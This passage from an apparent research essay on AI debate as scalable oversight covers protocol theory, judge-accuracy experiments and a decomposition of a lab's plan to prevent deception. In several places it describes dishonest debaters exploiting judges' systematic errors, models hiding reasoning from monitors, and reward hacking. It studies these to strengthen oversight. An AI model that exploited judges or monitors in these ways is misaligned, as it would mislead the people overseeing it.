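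The difficulty is that an honest Alice with 10,000 correct steps gains only 0.0001 on the last question if Bob gives the same estimates. To tell the two cases apart, the judge would need something like 10,000 leaf answers, which is what debate was supposed to avoid. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot change the conclusion much. A step of the argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth,

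probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A lower ρ means a sturdier argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of the studies support it. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong. Choosing that quarter at random gives each supporting study a 1/4 chance of being wrong and changes the conclusion every time, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, a single error can overturn it. Choosing that error at random gives each subclaim only a 1/10 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 10.

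If Alice is honest and has a stable argument whose subclaims she can answer correctly, she can reach a known minimum score against any Bob. If Alice is wrong, Bob can keep her average score low with computing power comparable to hers, even if the argument is obfuscated. The bound on the computing power Bob needs contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few parts.

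The main theorem in the first version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error. The July 2026 revision defines stability by the overall probability of each subclaim, as above.

The protocol treats the human's answer to the leaf question as the truth. Stability allows for small errors in Bob's probabilities, but a wrong answer from the judge can still do harm. The protection against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, with Bob adapting to how Alice argues. That suits training, but it gives weaker assurance to a laboratory with one question about Plan A.

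### How many answers the judge has to give

Two results from 2026 concern the cost to the judge, but they count different things. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits of a debate that the judge has to read, a measure they call debate query complexity. Suppose a question comes down to a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob points to one that is supposedly wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes at most

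log₂(s) + 3 queries

The limit is therefore 23 queries for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. More generally, if a judge reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, the questions they can decide are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed, reasonably short piece of advice for each input length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the question. That is close to the minimum for a question whose answer depends on the whole input, and the proven upper limit can be higher, as the circuit example shows. Most of the queries in that example read Bob's pointer, and the judge then checks one gate by a known rule, so 20 queries do not mean 20 human judgements. The theorem assumes that this check is always right and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob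 can always find the faulty gate. It is still an open problem how the count changes when the judge must consult human values or the debaters have limited computing power.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* deals with limited debaters and counts the questions the human judge is actually asked. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob can then show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that favour the ones the conclusion depends on most, and the debate continues there. At the last level, the judge answers a leaf question, and Alice loses if the judge disagrees with her answer.

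For example, Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a modelling assumption, and she lists 66 that she says do. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must fail to support the assumption, so checking one at random will expose a false listing about a quarter of the time. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single wrong listing could be enough to overturn the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he can reject that argument as too sensitive.

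The measure of sensitivity is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate. Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each level, so over d levels

chance of catching a false answer ≥ 1/ρ^d

With ρ = 4 and three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the error. A laboratory would need at most 191 such debates for a 95% chance of catching it. The judge would answer one question per debate, or 191 in total, while the full tree has about 970,000 leaf questions if every claim has 99 subclaims.

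The guarantee applies to each question separately, so it suits a single decision about Plan A better. Each debater also does best by being honest, whatever the other does. The paper proves that, for a given tree, any method that treats human judgement as an oracle needs at least roughly ρ^d human answers, so it calls the protocol instance-optimal. Using fewer would require knowing something about how people reach their judgements.

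But the protocol assumes that the human judge answers every leaf question correctly, and repeating the debate makes this assumption harder to meet. If Alice is correct, she should win all 191 debates, so one loss is enough to reject the claim. If the judge made independent mistakes on 1% of leaf questions, Alice would lose at least one debate about 85% of the time.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater and has one AI system prove its answer to a judge who can consult the oracle. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, this works when the result would still hold if a small share of the oracle's answers were wrong, or when the oracle's answers follow a certain algebraic pattern. Human judgements are unlikely to follow such a pattern, so an alignment argument would have to meet the first condition. The whole computation must also be fixed at the start, whereas debaters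 can work out their argument as they go.

### A tree for Plan A

The debater for Plan A might break down the claim that the next model will be safe from deception as follows:

- The method reduced deception in the models tested.
  - Is the training and scoring code correct? (crisp)
  - Were the test questions absent from the training data? (crisp)
  - Did the scores also improve on the benchmark written after training? (crisp)
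- The scores reflect honest behaviour outside tests.
  - Does the improvement remain when researchers remove the known signs of a test? (crisp once they have run the experiment)
  - Are the reports that the benchmark marks as honest free of misleading omissions? (fuzzy, but often easy to judge with the experiment logs)
  - Does the benchmark cover the kinds of deception that matter? (fuzzy, partly conceptual)
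- The improvement will carry over to the next model.
  - Did the effect hold steady as the tested models got larger? (crisp)
  - How much does a result on a small test model say about the next one? (hard to supervise)
  - Would the tests catch a kind of deception that only a more capable model can carry out? (hard to supervise)

The debater for Plan A has to turn the question about the small test model into a definite claim, for example that the result is strong enough evidence to rely on.

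Plan A needs all three branches, and each branch needs all of its parts. An argument that needs three things has ρ = 3, so a random path down this tree has at least a 1 in 9 chance of reaching a false answer. With only nine leaf questions, the judge might as well answer them all. The protocols become useful when answering a question takes a much larger argument, as the first one does. The code may be thousands of lines long, too much for the judge to read. The debater for Plan B might claim that the scoring script counts refusals as honest answers, and point to the line that does it. The judge can check that line, or run the script on a few refusals.

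However, nobody can settle the question about the small test model by pointing to a line of text. Suppose researchers trained a small model to deceive, applied the method, and the deception stopped. The debater for Plan A says the method removed the tendency to deceive. The debater for Plan B replies that the small model deceived because researchers had trained it to, and that the next model might deceive for a different reason.

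Bowkis and colleagues use almost the same question to show the limits of decomposition. They point out that current methods of scalable oversight assume that one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. In alignment, experts will still disagree on some of the small questions. A mistake about an experiment's relevance could invalidate every safety assessment that relies on it. They think decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but it is unknown whether this holds for the hard questions in alignment.

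The debaters can try to split the question further, asking whether the method also works on small models that researchers taught to deceive in other ways, and whether it works on a larger model trained in the same way. Researchers can test both. The judge would still have to decide whether deception in the next model would resemble any of the cases the researchers created, which is hardly easier than the original question.

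The split still helps, because the judge now knows which results matter and what they leave uncertain. But Plan A depends on every part of the tree. If the other eight answers are favourable and the judge can only guess at this one, the verdict on the whole plan is also a guess, however carefully the judge answered the easier questions.

Before the debate, a laboratory can get some indication of whether the split has helped by asking several people to judge the whole plan and several others to answer the leaf questions, all working separately. If people disagree about a leaf question as much as about the plan, the debaters should try a different split. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the people may all be making the same mistake.

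The tree may also leave something out. All nine answers could favour Plan A even if the training had made the model better at hiding its reasoning from the researchers who monitor it. Barnes and Christiano met a similar problem when dishonest debaters made statements that were each true but misleading together. In every round, they added a question about which answer the statements supported together, and let the debaters argue about that too.

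*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* assumes that everyone agrees at the start on a simple rule for combining the answers, and that people can easily check whether a split is valid. A majority vote over papers meets these conditions, but a safety argument may not, especially when its answers are uncertain and depend on one another. The debater for Plan B should therefore be able to add missing branches before the debaters choose a path through the tree. The judge then has to decide whether the revised tree covers the danger, which may be one of the hardest questions in the debate.

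## Choose judges by their measured accuracy

Methods that break an argument into leaf questions assume that the judge answers those questions correctly. Researchers have tested how reliable judges are by staging debates on questions with known answers and counting the judges' mistakes.

A judge's score after a debate means little without a comparison, since the judge may have already known the answer or might have done equally well with a single adviser. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer unopposed. Experimenters generally make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time.

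### The trials of 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on hard reading-comprehension questions. These short debates did not make judges more accurate, according to the survey of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did find a gain from debate. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Debaters could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and judges could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. Most participants came from New York University's debate team and took turns as debaters and judges.

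When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 13% of the time, while human consultants doing the same fooled them 40% of the time. Consultancy can therefore look safe just because the consultant is bad at deceiving people.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge but used language models as debaters. They swapped the order of the two answers in case judges favoured one position. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, and debate also helped language models acting as judges. Judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

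In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters. Some of the earlier success may have come from debaters showing the judge evidence it could not otherwise see, which is easier than improving the judge's reasoning.

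### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the story experiments had no reason to prefer either answer beforehand, but someone judging Plan A and Plan B will often have worked on alignment for years and already formed a view.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. In one condition two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, and in the other a single copy acted as consultant. The models could cite reference sources, and the judges could question the models. Each condition had 448 sessions.

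Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but sceptics were only 4.7 points more accurate. It is safer not to rely on the difference among sceptics, because the main text gives p = 0.2, which is not statistically significant, while a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

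Debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics about 7 points more accurate. Its leads over consultancy differ because consultancy made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate. The lead among mainstream judges therefore makes debate look much more useful to them than it was.

Consultants did the most harm to judges who began with the right answer. When the consultant argued against that answer, only 49.3% of these judges kept it. Consultancy also left judges with misplaced confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges' stated probabilities after consultancy were less accurate than that.

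However, the two groups were almost equally accurate at the start (64.2% and 62.0% in the debate condition). Sceptical views about the pandemic did not lead people to the wrong answer on most of these claims, so the experiment is a limited test of whether debate can correct a mistaken belief.

### Ten scientific topics and 507 people

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues built their experiment around such beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each topic, they wrote ten specific questions, one true general statement and one false one. They called participants who chose the true statement "grounded" and those who chose the false one "erroneous".

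The general belief was meant to make one specific answer more tempting. Someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and will find it more likely that the government paid for some research and gave up.

Each participant chose between two specific statements, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant judged only one debate, so they could not learn from earlier ones. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single consultant for three rounds.

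Carro and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of grounded and erroneous judges in each condition, so if one kind was too common, a script removed some of them at random. Without this balancing, a group might have had few mistakes to correct because nearly all its judges were grounded, or few right answers that could change to wrong ones because nearly all were erroneous.

There were always two statements to choose from, so chance performance, the score expected from tossing a coin, was 50%.

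| Condition | Judges or groups | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 judges | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 judges | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion among people | 127 judges | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 judges | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
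| Vote weighted by confidence after debate | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 92 judges in the main debate condition started below chance because the false statements were designed to fit a false belief. Erroneous judges' accuracy rose from 20.0% before the debate to 44.4% after it, while grounded judges' accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Debate moved many erroneous judges in the right direction, but as a group they still did worse than chance.

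The overall improvement was statistically significant (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). But 53 of the 92 judges (57.6%) were right, and 92 coin tosses would give at least 53 heads about 9% of the time. The experiment is fairly good evidence that debate made these judges more accurate, but much weaker evidence that it made them better than chance.

### Why the starting points matter

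Comparing the 16-point gain from debate with the small loss from consultancy can mislead, because the debate group began ten points lower and had more wrong answers to correct. It began lower partly because 45 of its 92 judges started with the wrong answer, compared with 32 of the 80 in consultancy. If the debate judges had ignored what they read and tossed coins, their expected score would still have risen from 41.3% to 50%, a gain of almost nine points.

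Comparing only the final scores ignores the debate group's worse start. The final gap is also about nine points, and with groups of this size, two equally good methods would differ by that much about one time in four. Finding a significant improvement within the debate group but no significant change within the consultancy group doesn't show that the two methods differ.

Judges' changes of mind are more informative. In the debate condition, 19 of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one (35%), and 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one (11%). In consultancy, 16 of the 39 who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one (41%), but 18 of the 41 who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one (44%).

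The consultant corrected mistakes about as often as the debate did, but talked many more people out of correct answers. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment behaved in much the same way. In both experiments, the main benefit of an opponent may be that it protects a judge who is already right. This would matter for Plan A, because a judge who correctly doubts the plan is safer hearing a skilled advocate for it if someone else can respond.

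The size of the benefit is less certain than the headline gain of 16 points, and about ten points is a better estimate. In the two discussion conditions, participants first read the same kind of debate, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Neither gain was significant by itself. Across all three conditions, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48% to 59%. This combined group also started close to the consultancy group's 51.3%.

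Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different subtopic after the debate, to test whether what they had learned carried over. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, close to the main debate group's accuracy. The true difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 percentage points in one direction to 13 in the other, so this result only weakly suggests that the benefit carries over.

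### How much to trust a confident judge

Judges' average confidence rose from 58.2 to 67.9 with debate. It rose more with consultancy, from 57.4 to 73.4, although accuracy fell slightly, so a laboratory shouldn't take a judge's growing confidence as a sign that the procedure is working.

Confidence was a more useful guide to which verdicts were correct after a debate. The debate and deliberation judges whom Carro and colleagues pooled for this analysis were 61.3% accurate overall. Accuracy was 74.0% among judges with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% among those with at least 85, but only 27.6% of the judges met the higher threshold.

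A laboratory with many similar questions could therefore keep the confident verdicts and study the other questions further. But it couldn't treat a confidence of 85 as an 85% chance of being right, because a quarter of these very confident judges were wrong. Michael and colleagues also found overconfidence in the story debates, where judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

Judges who were less confident before the debate seemed to gain about 4 to 5 points more from it. The difference was not significant, so it isn't a good reason to prefer less confident judges.

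### Voting and discussion

Human judges were most accurate when panels of three used weighted voting, in which a more confident judge's verdict counted for more. Carro and colleagues formed these panels afterwards by grouping participants who had read the same debate and combining their separate verdicts, so the judges never met as a panel.

Weighting the votes made little difference. Weighted voting gave the right answer for 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority, and the debate raised accuracy by 19.4 percentage points under both methods. The members' initial beliefs mattered much more. With weighted voting, groups with a grounded majority were right 86.1% of the time after the debate, compared with 44.4% for groups with an erroneous majority.

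Real discussion did not measurably improve accuracy, but confidence rose. In one condition, two to four people talked online for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. When one person discussed the question with two language models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant increase, and confidence rose from 71.1 to 76.1.

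The discussions were short and the participants were strangers, so longer meetings between colleagues might go differently. But a laboratory loses nothing by collecting each judge's written verdict before the judges talk. It can then see whether the discussion changed their answers or only made them more confident.

### Model judges gained less reliably

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models less capable than the debater, most of which already had considerable knowledge of the topics. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed significance. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

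To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to answer as if they believed either the true or the false general statement. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 follow its instructions more closely. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the assigned belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its assigned mistakes, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. It is unclear how well these results reflect changes of mind, because the instructions told each model to answer from an assigned viewpoint but also to revise it for strong reasons. A model that kept its false belief may just have been following its instructions.

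The accuracy of some small models depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B, with no assigned belief, was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second.

Discussion also made some panels of models less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. A copy in the minority changed its answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a copy in the majority. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that used a mix of models and assigned them different personal backgrounds. Overall, panels of seven were no better than panels of three.

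Rahman and colleagues had better results with model judges. After debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time by default and up to 78.5% when told to adopt a human participant's background and beliefs. People were right 70.1% of the time. The two experiments used different questions and instructions, so they don't show that either kind of judge is generally better. A laboratory would have to test the model it planned to use.

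### When a critic helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains more specifically when debate works. One model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a copy of that model acts as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The critic and the lone adviser in the consultancy condition can each argue for the side they rate as correct.

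The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can reward a judge who always gives the same verdict. For the verdict "correct",

F1 = 2 × right verdicts / (2 × right verdicts + wrongly accepted answers + wrongly rejected answers)

where "right verdicts" counts correct answers that the judge accepted. They calculated the same score for the verdict "incorrect" and took the average. Suppose three-quarters of the answers are correct and the judge accepts all of them. Its accuracy is 75%, but its two F1 scores are 0.86 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

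Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points. One of those gains shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The other two pairs showed no real difference. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims; neither was true of the other two pairs.

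*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree, a kind of branching network, to match a requested total. The smallest possible total for a tree with n points is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a case with three points and a requested total of 3, found that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

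In the failed case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The judge made a table that seemed to check this, but the table relied on a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not contain. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence.

Weaker judges often summarised the critic's objection without checking it. Among the correct verdicts reviewed for one pair, the judge had done its own checking in 82% under consultancy but only 31% under debate. In the successful pairs, later rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict, and 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same when the judge saw only the critic's opening statement.

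Elasky and colleagues could not tell which condition mattered more, because they had five pairs and the two conditions were always present or absent together. The successful pairs were also the most capable. Their explanation still gives a laboratory something to watch for in human judges. If the debater for Plan B says that the scoring script counts refusals as honest answers, the laboratory can see whether the judge opens the script or just notes the claim.

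### How alignment research differs from the test questions

All of these experiments had an answer key, which an alignment plan lacks. In the story debates, the judges saw the right answer after each session and could learn from their mistakes.

The source of the debaters' advantage also differs. In the story experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and they could prove what it said by quoting it. Some disputes about Plan A are similar, because the debaters may have read thousands of pages of logs and can show the judge the relevant line. The 84% and 88% scores are most relevant to those disputes. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had greater knowledge and skill but no verified quotations, and the judges reached only about 59% accuracy. That experiment is closer to a dispute over how much people can learn about a large model by studying a smaller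 one.

The arguments in the experiments were short. Debates in Carro and colleagues' study had at most about 600 words, and the human debates about stories averaged fewer than three rounds. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were difficult because people didn't know the subject, and that answering them didn't take many steps of reasoning. A case for Plan A might depend on dozens of experiments, and these results don't show how quickly a judge's accuracy would fall as the argument grew.

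Experts also agree much more about the test questions than about alignment. Michael and colleagues used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer. Even then, the debaters rated the official answer as ambiguous or wrong about 13% of the time. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether current models are well aligned, so a judge who disagrees with some of them is not necessarily wrong. For the same reason, it would be hard to measure a judge's accuracy on the whole plan.

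### Lay people, experts or a panel

Lay judges are a reasonable choice for leaf questions that come down to something they can look up, if they can follow the material. Debate raised non-experts' accuracy to between 84% and 88% when there was a text to quote from. Their results on unfamiliar science are too poor to justify letting one lay judge decide whether to go ahead with Plan A.

None of these experiments used experts in the subject as judges, so the case for experts rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. An expert could check an objection that a lay person would have to take on trust, and the results with code and logic suggest that such checks matter. But an expert may also know enough to gain little from the debaters, or already hold a firm view about the plan. A laboratory can't tell from a candidate's years of experience which of these will matter more, so it should test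 experts in the same way as everyone else.

The judges in the story experiment differed a lot in accuracy. The best two got all 36 of their combined debates right, and the better half all scored at least 90%. Some of this variation was probably luck. A judge who is right 84% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting 18 out of 18, so one perfect record among 19 participants would not be surprising.

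A panel is worth using if its members judge separately. Before the debate, the laboratory should ask candidates which plan they favour and choose some from each side, because the panels that began with most members wrong usually stayed wrong. Members should vote before they discuss the question, and nobody should have to join a consensus. The evidence doesn't favour a large panel or a complicated way of weighting votes.

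A short test won't separate the candidates. A judge who is right 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 questions, and from about 72% to 88% on 100. The laboratory should retest its best scorers on new questions before relying on them, since some of them will have been lucky the first time.

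## Allow for errors that judges share

A judge's 99% score on a test is an average over that test's questions. In a debate, the debaters influence which questions the judge answers, and these may be much harder for the judge than those on the test.

Suppose the argument over Plan A has 1,000 leaf questions, and the judge would answer 990 of them correctly. If the person running the debate picked a leaf at random, the judge would get it wrong 1% of the time. But a debater who knows which ten the judge would get wrong, and can steer the dispute to one of them, wins every time.

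The debater could find a bad leaf without any deep insight into the judge, by trying questions on a good imitation of the judge and seeing which ones it gets wrong. If it tried 100 of the 1,000 questions, it would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten bad ones. Whether it could then steer the debate to that leaf depends on the rules. Some protocols pick the branch partly at random, which makes steering harder, but the debater who splits a claim into subclaims still decides which leaf questions exist.

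The ten leaves are dangerous because the judge's error on them is systematic, the same every time. Suppose instead that the judge understands all 1,000 questions but slips on any of them 1% of the time, perhaps from tiredness. No leaf is worse than another, so steering gains nothing. The laboratory could ask three such judges and take the majority answer, which would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If all three judges shared a systematic error, the majority would be wrong as often as one judge.

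Average accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a judge tends to make. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling human judges with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. For example, two judges might each assess equal numbers of sound and unsound plans, with the lenient judge approving 84% of the sound plans and 50% of the unsound ones, and the strict judge approving 50% and 16%. Both are right 67% of the time, and by the theory's measure they are equally good at telling the plans apart. But the lenient judge approves about three times as many unsound plans, and that difference matters far more to a laboratory considering Plan A than their equal accuracy does.

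### Debaters that exploit the judge

Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata called for solutions to it in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which concerns debates that break a claim down step by step. According to Carro and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the paper shows that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce the risk.

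Voudouris, Witte and Akata also argue that judges should be assessed on the worst claims a debater could reach. Most debate experiments don't measure this. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so their results describe average performance. A debater that could choose its claims might have misled the judge more.

Two recent experiments suggest that the danger is real. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., October 2026) reported that, in a study of 369 people, presentation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points whichever side was right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., August 2026) found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, but that exploitation of the judge remained a risk.

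*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* revisited the 2018 experiment in which a judge sees only part of an image. When the judge received no further training, consultancy became less accurate as the agents grew more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate as before. But debate barely beat a method without debaters, which combined the same judge's verdicts on randomly chosen parts of the image. The theory of debate predicts that an opponent will catch lies, but here the opponent seemed to do little of that and mostly limited how far an agent could exploit the judge. If the same is true of arguments in words, a laboratory might get much of the benefit of debate by showing judges different selections of the evidence.

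### Letting the opponent overrule some answers

UK AISI's 2025 post on systematic human errors tries to make debate safe even though some human answers are wrong. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which ones:

probability that the human answer to a random question is wrong ≤ ε

One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. In the post, Bob also chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

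In the earlier example of 1,000 leaves, with ε set at 1%, Bob can mark up to ten leaves and change their answers. If Alice's claim is false and depends on the judge's ten mistakes, an honest Bob can correct them. But a dishonest Bob can replace ten correct answers with false ones, so Alice wins only if her conclusion survives any ten changes. If she claims that most of the answers favour her, and 600 do, Bob can reduce this to 590 and she still wins. If she needs all 1,000 to favour her, Bob can defeat her by changing one, even when every answer is correct.

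If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that tolerates this share of errors. UK AISI is less sure what happens when debaters have limited computing power, since they can only guard against sets of bad questions they can describe.

The rule's caution suits Plan A. If the debater for Plan A has to take Alice's role, a mistake by the judge is less likely to get an unsafe plan approved, but some safe plans also fail. A plan that depends on each of nine leaf answers would fail if Bob could overrule just one. To pass, the debater for Plan A would need several separate lines of evidence for each part of the case.

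The hardest part is deciding which questions the 1% refers to. Trained debaters may lead the judge to very unusual questions. If the 1% refers to the questions people normally receive, and the unusual ones make up less than 1% of those, people could be wrong about every unusual question and still satisfy the assumption.

Alternatively, the 1% could refer to the questions that debates actually reach. The laboratory can identify these by watching trained debaters. It would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly, which is doubtful if the debaters have learned to look for questions that people get wrong.

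A commenter on the post raised the opposite problem with an imagined debate about whether a certain computer program ever stops running. The judge can consult a source that knows the answer for every program. Questions relevant to this one program are a tiny share of all such questions, so Bob could overrule every one of them. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her answer without the source. The commenter wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, but a dispute about one training method has the same feature. Questions about that method are a tiny share of the questions people answer, so counting over a broad enough set of questions would let Bob overrule the whole case for Plan A.

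A rule that covers every possible question is also too large to write down. UK AISI suggests replacing it with cross-examination of Cliff, a copy of Bob from the start of the debate. The person running the debate asks Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. When the debate reaches a leaf, Cliff says whether Bob may overrule the answer. But Cliff must have worked out the judge's weak points in advance, which could be very hard, and UK AISI has no definite solution to this.

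A laboratory with a single debate can use a simpler version of this idea. Before the judge gives a verdict, the debater for Plan B could name one or two leaf questions that people are especially likely to get wrong and explain why. The laboratory would then check whether Plan A still has enough support if the answers to those questions are reversed. This only helps against weak points that the debater for Plan B can identify, but it requires no estimate of ε.

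### What a panel can correct

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is to add more judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the mathematics to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first and simplest jury theorem in 1785. It applies when a group chooses between two answers by majority vote. If the voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

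Suppose each of seven judges is right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least four of them are right is

35 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4³ + 21 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4² + 7 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4 + 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.71

so the panel is right about 71% of the time. If all seven make the same mistakes, they always vote together, and the panel is right 60% of the time. The six extra judges add nothing except an impression of unanimity.

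Real panels usually fall somewhere in between. A standard way to describe this is the effective panel size, the number of independent judges that would reduce random error as much as the actual panel does. Let K be the number of judges and ρ the correlation between any two judges' errors. (This ρ has nothing to do with the ρ that measures how sensitive an argument is to mistakes.) If each judge's error has variance v, the average of K judges has variance

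v × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

The average of n independent judges has variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives

effective panel size = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Seven judges with an error correlation of 0.5 have an effective size of 7 / 4, or 1.75. Adding more judges would barely help, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

| Correlation between errors | Effective size of a panel of seven | Highest effective size for any panel |
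|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula is exact for averages, such as the average of several probability estimates, but only approximate for majority votes, whose accuracy depends on how the correlation arises. For example, the correlation is 0.5 if all seven judges answer alike on half of the questions and independently on the other half. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority vote would then be right about 65.5% of the time.

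A laboratory can estimate the correlation between two judges' errors by counting how often both are wrong on questions with known answers. If each is wrong on 40% of the questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 16%. If both are instead wrong on 28%, the correlation is (0.28 − 0.16) / (0.4 × 0.6), or 0.5. Counting how often the judges agree would not work, because two very good judges agree nearly all the time even if they share no mistakes.

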